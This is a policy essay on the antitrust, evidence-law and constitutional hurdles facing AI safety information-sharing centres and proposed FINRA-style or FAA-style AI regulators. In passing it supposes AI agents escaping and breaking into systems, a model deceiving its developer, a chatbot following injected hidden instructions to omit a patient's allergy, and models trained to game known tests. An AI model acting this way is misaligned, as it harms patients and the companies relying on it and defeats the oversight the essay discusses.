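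If three labs' models will all explain how to make a toxin when asked in a certain way, the first lab to notice could tell the other two. Competitors can break antitrust law by exchanging information, but the legal risk usually comes from sharing prices. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against cardboard box makers who had told each other their latest prices, although they had not agreed on what to charge.

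Security information is much safer to share under antitrust law. In 2000 the Justice Department told the Electric Power Research Institute that it would not challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange cybersecurity information, partly because the companies would not discuss prices, purchasing or future products. The condition about future products would be awkward for AI labs, because a lab that reports that its unreleased model can design a virus also tells competitors what it may soon sell.

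The three labs could go further and agree that each will install a filter against the toxin question. Courts usually judge joint safety standards under the rule of reason. A rule that every lab must install at least this filter is legally safer than one that keeps labs from installing a better one. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for allegedly agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled.

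The riskiest choice would be for labs to agree not to release their next models until the filter works. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat such a pause as a limit on output and condemn it automatically. Even under the rule of reason, a safety justification might fail. An engineers' society once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favor of competition.

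The details of a pause matter. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, compares four designs from an earlier proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett:

1. Each lab decides for itself whether to pause. This raises little concern because there is no agreement.
2. The labs sign a contract to pause together when one lab's model fails a safety test. This carries a considerable risk.
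3. Each lab signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, who tells all of them to pause when any model fails. This is easier to defend, but one lab's failure still stops another lab's work.
4. A law requires the pause. Obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

An AI center would most resemble the auditor in the third design. The contract we imagined earlier would let a center's director stop a lab's test for 48 hours after an agent escapes. Such a stop should be safer than a joint pause because it is short, depends on an event anyone can check, and applies only to the lab that had the problem.

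### When a center punishes its members

A center that only circulates warnings leaves each lab to decide how to respond. If the center also fines or expels labs that break joint rules, a plaintiff, who has to prove an agreement, can use its rulebook and list of penalties to do so. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as verification and consequences for cheating, are also the evidence that the labs agreed to pause.

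A penalty can also be illegal in itself. In the 1930s a guild of dress designers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of its members' designs, a practice known in antitrust law as a group boycott. The guild sent inspectors into shops, held hearings and fined members who broke its rules. The Supreme Court ruled against the guild in 1941 and refused to consider whether copying was wrong.

Private bodies do have some room to enforce rules, as later Supreme Court cases show.

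In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private phone lines to Harold Silver, a Dallas bond dealer who relied on them, and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court said this would normally be an illegal boycott. Federal securities law made the exchange responsible for policing its members, which could have justified some penalties, but not one imposed without notice, reasons or a hearing. An AI center should offer all three to any lab it wants to punish. But fair procedure might not protect the center from antitrust liability, because no federal law makes it responsible for policing anyone.

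In a 1985 case about a cooperative of office supply stores, the Court softened its position on expulsion. Expulsion is automatically suspect only if the group has market power or controls something that its competitors need. This is a problem for a center, because expulsion is legally safest when it does the expelled member little harm. If hospitals and banks refused to buy models from labs outside the center, expulsion would become a serious threat to a frontier lab, but the lab would also have a much stronger lawsuit.

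Two more cases are about who makes the decisions. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a small company had invented a safety device for boilers. An executive of its dominant competitor sat on the society's boiler committee. He and the committee's chairman arranged for the society to issue a letter suggesting that the device was unsafe, and the competitor's salesmen showed the letter to customers. The Court held the society liable for what its volunteers had done in its name, even though the society gained nothing.

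*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a fire safety association's vote on whether to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model code. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no, and the proposal failed 394 to 390. Antitrust law generally lets companies lobby a government together, but the Supreme Court refused to extend that protection to lobbying a private association, even one whose code many states turn into law.

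If an OpenAI engineer sat on an AI center's committee and helped write a warning that a start-up's model was dangerous, the start-up could sue both the center and OpenAI. The center would do better to have people with no stake in the product decide whether to issue such warnings, and to publish the evidence where it safely can.

Informal government approval would not protect a center either. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies had no immunity for their scheme to prop up gasoline prices, even though federal officials may have known about it and tacitly approved it. An invitation from Homeland Security or a voluntary accord at the White House would therefore not exempt a center from the Sherman Act. FINRA is in a stronger position because Congress put it under the SEC's supervision.

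### What the 2015 sharing law protects

Congress has already made an exception for cybersecurity. The 2015 sharing law protects companies that exchange "cyber threat indicators", meaning information needed to describe or identify a threat to a computer system. Examples are a software flaw, a way of defeating a security control, and the harm an attack did. It also protects the sharing of defensive measures, such as a rule that blocks a malicious file.

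The threat must involve an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a computer system or the information on it. The law excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service. Applying this definition to AI takes some guesswork, so the answers below are likely readings.

| What a lab might report | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Malware that a thief used to copy model weights | Yes | It attacked a computer system |
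| Files planted to corrupt a model during training | Probably | They damage the integrity of stored information |
| Hidden text that gets a bank's chatbot to reveal a customer's account | Probably | It exposes confidential information |
| Methods that a lab's agents used to break into another company | Probably | The break-in was unauthorized, even if no person planned it |
| Distillation through thousands of accounts | Disputed | It may only break the terms of service, though false identities help the case for coverage |
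| A jailbreak that produces instructions for a toxin | Doubtful | The answer is dangerous, but nobody's computer or data is under attack |
| A model that deceives its developer in a test | Probably not | There may be no threat to any computer system |

The law gives covered information three kinds of protection.

The first exemption, from antitrust law, lets companies exchange threat indicators and help each other against attacks, as long as they do it for cybersecurity. They still may not fix prices, organize boycotts, or swap customer lists or future competitive plans.

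The second protection is from lawsuits over the sharing itself, if the company first removes personal information it knows is irrelevant to the threat. If a bank shares details of a malicious invoice, its customers can't sue it for sharing them, but they can still sue it for failing to keep the thief out.

The third set of protections applies to reports that go to the federal government. The public can't obtain them through records requests, the company keeps its trade secrets and legal privileges, and regulators may not use the reports to punish lawful activity. These protections do not fully cover a report that a lab sends only to a private center.

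Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in reading the law to protect some research shared between labs, but recommends an explicit AI exemption because it is uncertain whether that reading is right. A lab's lawyer would probably also want the explicit exemption, since the lawyer would be blamed if the reading were wrong.

#### A law that keeps expiring

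The 2015 law was due to expire on September 30, 2025, and lapsed when the government shut down the next day. Congress has since revived it for short periods. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) counts two lapses, while *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports "a handful". In September 2026, a stopgap spending law moved the expiry date to December 11 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

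By December 9, two days before the deadline, Congress had not finished another extension of the sharing law. That day the House voted 344 to 74 for a bill to fund most of the government until March 19, as Freking (2026) reported in *The House passes a short-term government funding bill*. The bill would also extend the sharing law, according to Matishak. But the Senate was working on its own larger package.

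The Trump administration and business groups both want a longer renewal. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law and wants any long renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He loses the chair in January, when Democrats take over the Senate, so a longer renewal may become easier.

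Information that a company shares while the law is in force stays protected after the law expires, but a report filed after a lapse might have no protection. That makes the law a poor basis for a center that wants engineers to send warnings within hours, because lawyers first have to check whether it is still in force.

### The Schiff–Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, want to create a similar antitrust exemption for AI. They introduced S. 5105, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, on July 23, 2026. It covers six risks:

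- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distills or weaponizes AI in a way that seriously threatens national security
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with significant effects on security or public health
- AI makes it substantially harder for people to monitor, control or shut it down
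- AI improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
- someone gains unauthorized access to AI, either creating one of these risks or acting for one of the four countries

This list would cover the toxin jailbreak and many cases of a model deceiving its developer. It would not cover the hospital chatbot that leaves an allergy out of a summary, unless the problem was widespread enough to disrupt critical infrastructure.

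The bill allows companies to exchange information or assistance about a covered risk without having to tell the government. They may also agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI, but must first send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, naming the risk and the scope of the restriction. The bill doesn't require the department's approval or a waiting period, so companies could stop a release the same day they send notice. It also doesn't require an end date for the restriction.

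The bill also requires recipients to use shared information for AI security and to have reasonable internal controls against other uses. A lab that learned about a rival's unreleased model from a safety report would lose the exemption if it passed the details to its sales team.

If somebody sues, the companies have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk. Under the bill, this means that no more than an insubstantial part of the action served other purposes. If one of the three labs was running late and privately welcomed the delay, it could lose the exemption over emails that showed this, even if the danger was real.

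The attorney general could ask a court to stop the companies if they fail to prove their case. The attorney general could also win by showing that the agreement was likely to increase the covered risks overall, for example by keeping a useful defensive tool from hospitals and power companies. The bill keeps the companies' notices to the Justice Department secret.

The 2015 law warns against exchanging customer lists and future competitive plans, but the bill does not. The omission makes sense because labs need to compare suspicious accounts to catch distillation, and it is hard to arrange a joint delay without discussing release plans. But a cartel would also want to share this information.

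The exemption would help a center more with sharing information than with enforcing rules. It doesn't permit boycotts disguised as information sharing, so expelling a lab would remain risky. An agreement on a common filter might not qualify for the exemption either, unless a court accepts that the filter limits the model's use.

### Do labs need an exemption?

Schnabel and Crane make the best case for the bill in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published in Just Security. They helped develop an earlier version of the proposal, and their organization, the Law Reform Institute, advised the sponsors. They mainly argue that legal review is too slow. A researcher who finds a flaw in a rival's model needs to call the rival the same day, but a company lawyer may need weeks to decide whether the call is legal. The Justice Department can review a plan in advance, but this often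 takes months.

Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had made its members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all. According to Senator Adam Schiff's office, Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models for distillation. Google and Health-ISAC support the bill.

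Federal guidance might remove some of the fear without a new law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them as outdated in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now a vice chair of the AI task force, dissented. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidelines should contain, and several groups asked for advice on AI security. By August the agencies had not issued new guidelines.

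In cybersecurity, antitrust guidance was not enough. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced in 2014 that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing legitimate threat information, but companies still worried, and Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act the next year. Schnabel and Crane add that guidance does not bind private plaintiffs or state governments.

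Even people who want clearer rules would keep any antitrust exemption narrow. Felstead, for example, opposes a general exemption for the labs and wants conditions that stop them from using joint safety work as a cover for collusion.

Smaller companies have reason to fear an antitrust exemption. Madhavi Singh describes the risk in an essay on Project Glasswing, a group of more than 40 companies that received early access to Anthropic's Mythos model to repair their software. Google could use the model to secure its browser before its rivals secured theirs. CrowdStrike was a member, but smaller security firms were not. Singh argues that excluding them could count as a group boycott, and suggests that the Justice Department review the project. The department reviewed medical suppliers' plans on a faster schedule during the COVID-19 pandemic.

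The bill would protect small developers that want to cooperate, but it would not require large developers to include them. An AI center could reduce this problem by admitting any company that meets published security conditions and sharing a safe version of each warning with everyone else.

Much of the evidence that antitrust law prevents cooperation comes from the labs, which have other reasons for keeping secrets. They signed the Forum's sharing agreement in 2025 without any exemption. There is still a strong case for protecting the exchange of facts, because it does little harm to competition and a delay in sharing them can be dangerous. The case for protecting joint delays is weaker, since the bill would let the companies decide when a delay starts and ends, though requiring an end date would help.

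Senators also tried to add a narrow AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Congress does not appear to have enacted either version.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued their makers, OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, in federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs want to represent subscribers nationwide, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

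The case is mostly about September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development for the sake of safety. Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly responded in support. The subscribers argue that this was an agreement to improve AI more slowly than competition would have required, and that it makes their subscriptions less valuable.

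The subscribers will have to show that the four men agreed with each other to do something, since agreeing with the same essay is not enough. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that a plaintiff can't rely on competitors' similar behavior alone. The subscribers will also struggle to calculate damages, because nobody knows how good a chatbot would have been without the alleged deal. But they can quote Altman, who wrote that the companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work on assuring each other about safety.

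Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to cover some safety conversations. A waiver from the Justice Department would stop the department from suing, but it wouldn't stop the subscribers. Only Congress could block their suits, and S. 5105 in its current form would still require the companies to prove their good faith in court.

The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December. Even if the companies win, the suit gives their lawyers a reason to keep engineers out of joint meetings, and any records of those meetings could become evidence.

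### How a shared report becomes evidence

In the earlier hospital example, a model obeyed a hidden instruction and left a drug allergy out of a patient's summary. Suppose the lab that made the model told an AI center in March that the model sometimes obeys hidden instructions, and the patient is injured in May and sues the lab.

The patient's lawyers can demand the lab's relevant documents, including its report to the center. The center removed the lab's name, but this doesn't protect the lab, because the lawyers can ask the lab for the original. They can also subpoena the center. The report is powerful evidence because it shows that the lab knew about the flaw two months before the injury. If the lab did nothing in those two months, a jury might add punitive damages.

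The warning could also hurt the companies that received it. If a second lab had the same flaw but never tested for it after reading the warning in March, people later harmed by the flaw could prove that the lab had been warned. The hospital could have the same problem. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company not to join the center.

Lawyers sometimes try to protect an investigation by running it themselves, since their confidential advice is privileged. But sharing a document with outsiders can destroy the privilege, and a court may refuse to protect a document that the company would have needed even without a lawsuit. After a 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One, its lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. A court ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers who were suing it, noting that about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting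 firm had received copies. A center would send reports to even more readers, which could make them harder to protect.

Neither the 2015 law nor S. 5105 solves this problem. The 2015 law prevents lawsuits over sharing information, but the patient is suing over the injury. S. 5105 protects the notices that labs send to the Justice Department before a joint delay, but not the reports they send to each other. On November 12, the AI task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without worrying about legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The task force cannot change what a court admits as evidence.

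Congress has made such changes before. Under a 2005 law, a hospital can report a medical error to a private patient safety organization, and a patient who sues generally can't obtain the report. The patient can still get the medical records and question the doctors. The reports companies will file with CISA under the 2022 incident law also can't be used as evidence in a trial.

The hospital law would be the better template for an AI center, because it protects reports to a private body. A similar law for AI would keep the lab's March report out of court, but the patient could still demand the model's logs and the lab's test results. It would need to protect only what a lab writes for the center, or a lab could hide its ordinary records by attaching them to a report.

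## Proposals for an AI body with binding power, and what stands in the way

A law that kept safety reports out of court would make labs more willing to write them but wouldn't require them to. Several 2026 plans from Anthropic, the US Senate, Google and the head of Google's AI lab would go further and give a body power over the labs. They differ mainly on whether the industry or the government should write the rules.

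### Google's Frontier AI Regulatory Organization

Google's white paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), a private body that the industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. It suggests the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department as supervisor. The board would consist of independent directors and industry representatives. Because the organization would be private, it could pay market salaries, which would help it compete with AI labs for staff.

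A company would become a member by developing a frontier model. At first that could mean a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, the threshold California uses. Google considers this a poor measure of danger and wants a test of whether the model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

At first, each lab would write its own safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that the lab had followed it. Before releasing a major new model, the lab would attest to the FARO that it had kept to the framework. Once the FARO had adopted technical standards, auditors could test the models themselves.

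Google also wants limits on the auditors. They would work from a predefined set of documents, the lab could respond and plan its repairs before they finished the report, and only the FARO would receive the final version. A fixed list of documents protects trade secrets, but it is a poor way to find unexpected problems. For example, nobody drawing up such a list in early 2026 would have thought to include messages that OpenAI's agents were leaving for each other.

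The first stage would have the third grade of authority, since labs would have to file attestations and audit reports, and the second would have the fourth. Google doesn't say what the FARO could do to a lab that failed. The precedents it cites don't make this clear, because they range from FINRA, which can close a brokerage, to the American Medical Association, which doctors don't have to join. Google wants a national framework to cover incident reporting, among other subjects, but doesn't propose separating the people who would read the reports from those who would enforce the rules.

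### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on July 14. It is also based on FINRA, but the body it proposes would test models from the start. Labs would voluntarily hand over each frontier model up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to look for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.

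Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would therefore start at the first grade and end at the fifth, because it could then keep a product off the market. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs, a power that Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) mentions in its opening sentence.

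Hassabis writes that the change from voluntary to mandatory "could quickly follow", but doesn't say who would decide that the tests were ready. The labs would have a say in that decision because they would help design the early tests. Making the tests compulsory for every developer would also take an act of Congress, and a voluntary program that appears to be working would give opponents an easy argument against passing one. The June executive order already lets labs give the government a model for up to thirty days, so the voluntary stage would add less than it seems to.

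The plan's best technical idea is that the body should eventually write its own secret tests, because a lab can train a model to do well on a test the lab has seen.

Labs would also work with the body on serious flaws found after release. The body would again handle both information sharing and enforcement, so a lab that reported a jailbreak would be reporting it to the same body that would examine its next model.

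### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal for a FINRA-style body, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. The Chinese journalist 李 gives this account of the order in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, summarizing a report in The Information.

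OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three companies were working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* revealed that they meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. (It has no connection with SAFE, the exchange that Nvidia and its partners proposed in August.)

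The Standards Authority would set rules for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its founders had not decided exactly who could join, or whether it should test models itself or leave that to the Commerce Department's testing office. They did not expect to include Meta or the many developers of open models in the first round.

Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set out the proposed authority's enforcement powers. Without a statute, it can reach the second grade at most. The labs have copied FINRA's functions but not the law behind them, so an expelled lab could keep selling its models.

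It is also unclear whether the Standards Authority would collect incident reports or only write the rules for them. If it only wrote the rules, a separate AI center could receive the reports.

### An aviation regulator, and Anthropic's draft bill

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a government regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. The FAA holds the fifth grade of authority. It certifies each aircraft design before an airline can fly it, and it can ground planes before any objections are settled. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight, and the next day the FAA grounded 171 Boeing planes of the same type.

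Certifying a new airliner takes years, but AI labs release new models every few months, so an AI regulator would probably have to license the lab and its methods rather than certify every model, and test only models much more capable than their predecessors. It would also need its own experts to avoid relying on the labs' employees. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed and killed 346 people.

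Aviation keeps much of its information sharing separate from enforcement. Pilots send safety reports to NASA, and airlines pool flight data in a program run by the nonprofit MITRE, on the understanding that the FAA won't use the data to punish them. An AI regulator modeled closely on aviation would leave room for a separate AI information-sharing center.

The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress is much weaker than this. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, and The Next Web described it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That is formally the fifth grade, but it is weaker than the FAA's power to ground planes without first winning a lawsuit. Evaluators would not need a license. The reported terms cover evaluating and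 blocking models, but the body that blocks them would have no information sharing role. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

### The bills in the Senate

On September 29, the day six companies signed the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Any senator can block such a request by objecting, and Ted Cruz did (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Republicans kept two AI safety bills, including Warner's, off the fast track that month. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes both as efforts to pass binding safeguards. Binding safeguards would mean at least the third grade.

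The objection blocked a faster route to passage, but it was not a vote on the bill, so it is weak evidence of how many senators would support one. The slower route was also going badly. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported the same day that negotiators might not manage to introduce a joint bill before the election. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that an earlier draft from Senate negotiators had included a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, which is the fifth grade.

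Warner's separate Secure A.I. Development Act, from July, gives a clearer idea of what he wants. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), developers would have to register frontier models and give the NSA the weights at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 for every day the model stayed available. At that minimum, a lab could ignore the law for a year for $36.5 million, so the deterrent would depend heavily on how far above the minimum the government set the fines. The bill would also create a risk board at NIST and incident databases, putting information sharing and enforcement in one law, though not necessarily in one office.

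| Proposal | Who writes the rules | Grade | Where information sharing would sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's FARO | A private body under a federal agency | Third, then fourth | Inside, with no wall |
| Hassabis's standards body | A private body under federal oversight | First, then fifth | Inside |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Three labs | Second at most | Undecided |
| Amodei's aviation model | A federal agency | Fifth | Partly outside, if it copied aviation |
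| Anthropic's draft | Congress, with a court deciding each case | Fifth, in emergencies | No clear role |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Congress and federal agencies | Third, with fines | Federal databases |

Overriding state law may be the hardest part to negotiate. Labs want one national rule, but a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen told Senate leaders that Congress should set minimum standards that states can add to. In the same letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition also asks Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set the standards. Google's FARO would meet that demand only if its supervising agency did more than approve what the industry sent it.

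### How much supervision the Constitution requires

The Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress and enforcement to the president, so a private body cannot exercise either power on its own. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives set wages for the rest of the industry. Four years later it upheld a new law under which producers' boards only proposed prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. Under the test that courts drew from these cases, a private body may help govern as long as it stays subordinate to an agency with real control over it.

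The most detailed recent argument about how much control a government agency must have over a private rule-maker comes from horse racing. In 2020 Congress let a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write national rules on doping and track safety. The Federal Trade Commission had to approve any rule consistent with the statute, even if it thought the rule unwise. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court held that this made the private authority the real lawmaker. Congress responded within weeks by letting the commission change the authority's rules or write its own.

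That fixed the problem with rulemaking, but the courts then split over enforcement. The horseracing authority could investigate a trainer, bring charges and impose a penalty, which the commission could review afterward. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits accepted this arrangement. The Fifth Circuit rejected it in July 2024 because the private authority handled all enforcement until the case was over. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three rulings and told the courts to reconsider in light of its recent decision upholding a telephone subsidy program, in which a private company does the calculations and the Federal Communications Commission makes the decisions.

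*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* concerned whether FINRA could expel a firm before the SEC reviewed the decision. FINRA accused Alpine, a small Utah brokerage, of charging customers unreasonable fees, and later tried to expel it through a fast procedure. In November 2024 the appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for requesting a review had run out. An expelled brokerage cannot trade, so it might go out of business before it wins its appeal. The court let FINRA continue its case against Alpine, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in 2025.

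Congress could write a law for an AI body that takes these rulings into account. The law should let the supervising agency rewrite the body's standards. Google describes federal supervision with an "ultimate veto", but that may not be enough if the agency can veto only what violates the statute. The agency should also review an expulsion, or a ban on releasing a model, before it takes effect.

Review takes time, and an escaped AI agent can do a lot of damage in a week. A sensible arrangement would have the private body's experts recommend an emergency stop and a government official sign the order. This would mostly remove the constitutional problem, though the official would have to be on call at night.

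The Standards Authority avoids the problem altogether because it would use no government power, so a court could not find that Congress had delegated any. For the same reason, it could bind only the companies that signed its contracts, and it would have no federal supervision to cite in an antitrust case.

### Six rivals and their judge

FINRA has thousands of members, so no single one can do it much harm by complaining. A body for frontier AI might start with only the six companies that signed the accord. If it cost $300 million a year and the six split the bill equally, a lab that disliked a ruling could withhold $50 million, which might be most of the testing budget.

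The members would also be judging their competitors, which would give them motives unrelated to whether a model is safe. In an investigation of OpenAI, for example, Anthropic and Google would gain customers from a harsh ruling, but they would also have a reason to be lenient because they may be investigated next.

Smaller companies already distrust the idea. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them.

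*Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, suggests a second class of members to advise on the standards. These would be government laboratories, public interest groups, and banks and hospitals that use frontier models. If the AI labs rejected their advice, they could say so publicly or appeal to a government overseer. This would help, particularly because the hospitals would bear some of the harm, but advisers without votes could be overruled every time, so they would do better with seats on the board.

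Audit regulation has a better solution to the funding problem. Auditing is also very concentrated, with four firms auditing most large American companies. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect auditors. The SEC appoints its five members, no more than two of whom may be certified accountants. Most of the board's money comes from compulsory fees on the audited companies, so an auditor cannot cut off the board's funding by refusing to pay. An AI body could similarly collect a fee from large business customers of frontier models, if Congress required it.

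Staffing is harder to fix, because the people best able to test a frontier model have often worked at a lab, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one. The Standards Authority's planners reportedly discussed Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, as a scientific adviser. Even the accounting board had trouble when the audit firm KPMG hired some of its staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 in a settlement that also covered cheating on training exams. An AI body could make employees sell their shares and wait a year or two before joining a lab, but it would have to pay them enough to accept this.

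### Developers outside its reach

Suppose a Chinese company posts the weights of a powerful model on the internet. The company isn't a member, has no American office and charges nothing, so the body can't expel it or block its sales. A hospital in Ohio can download the model the same afternoon. If the company later discovers a dangerous flaw, it can't take the copies back.

Hassabis would apply the tests to every frontier model in the American market, wherever it comes from and whether its weights are open or closed. This would work reasonably well against a company that sells access to its model, because the company could lose its American customers. For an open model, the law would have to cover the American companies that host it or build it into their products, and it still wouldn't stop a criminal from running the model on his own computers.

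American labs can argue that strict rules would hand the market to foreign rivals. This is a fair objection to a long approval process, but it is weak against a requirement to report an escaped agent, because reporting takes a few days of staff time and causes the lab only some embarrassment. The labs with the most capable models are probably also the most likely to cause the first serious accident. As long as those labs are American, a body that covered only American labs would still cover many of the dangers nobody has seen before.

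An AI center can also provide useful information about models it doesn't govern. For example, it could test a new open model and warn hospitals about it without the developer's permission.

### The president's opposition

In September Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that he remained opposed to regulation. Democrats take over the Senate in January, but most bills need 60 votes there, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A law that Trump actively opposes is therefore unlikely before his term ends in January 2029.

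His administration has been more willing to control labs than to support laws for doing so. It forced Anthropic to take down two models in June. In August, ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". This gives labs some reason to prefer written rules, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a blueprint for federal legislation.

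The accord also encourages the companies to meet regularly and set standards, which CFR reads as implicit approval for a self-regulatory organization. CFR expects the AI task force to consider whether such a body needs legal backing. The task force's head, Jay Clayton, supervised FINRA as a former chair of the SEC, so he knows how much of FINRA's power comes from statute.

States and courts can act without Trump's signature. Florida is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau and colleagues. If a case like that ended in a settlement, a judge could order the lab to report incidents to an outside body and punish it for contempt if it didn't. The order would bind that lab but not its competitors.

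### Would enforcement end candor?

One serious objection to giving the body power to issue fines is that labs may stop writing down their mistakes. This concern is why NERC separates its information-sharing center from its enforcement staff, and why pilots report safety problems to NASA rather than the FAA. But labs have been slow to disclose problems even without a federal enforcer, as OpenAI was with Australia.

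The body can also set penalties so that labs do better by reporting escapes than by hiding them. Suppose a lab pays a $10 million penalty when it reports an escape, and the body discovers one in five of the escapes that labs hide. The penalty for a hidden escape that the body discovers must then exceed $50 million, or a lab that thinks only about money will keep quiet. The body could strengthen the incentive to report by raising the penalty for hiding an escape, lowering the penalty for reporting one, or getting better at finding hidden escapes.

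Sending the reports to a body other than the enforcer would be safer still. An AI center could receive them and keep them from the enforcer, under a separation like NERC's, while the enforcer did its own inspections and received a short formal notice of serious incidents. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that companies that might benefit from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them". Separating the two bodies fits with this, because the labs could run much of the center while the government kept control of the standards.

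### What could bind a lab without a new regulator

An AI body could get some of the power in these proposals sooner. Four of the five levers below need no new statute. Only the safe harbor needs one, and a state could pass it.

| Lever | What it could compel | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with penalties | Reports, inspections and short pauses | Labs that don't sign |
| Government procurement | Reports and security standards | Labs that don't sell to the government |
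| Access to cloud computing | Almost anything, by threatening to cut off computers | Labs with their own data centers |
| Insurance | Inspections and repairs | Labs that can pay for their own losses |
| Safe harbor for members | Whatever members must do to stay in good standing | Labs that fear lawsuits less than they fear rules |

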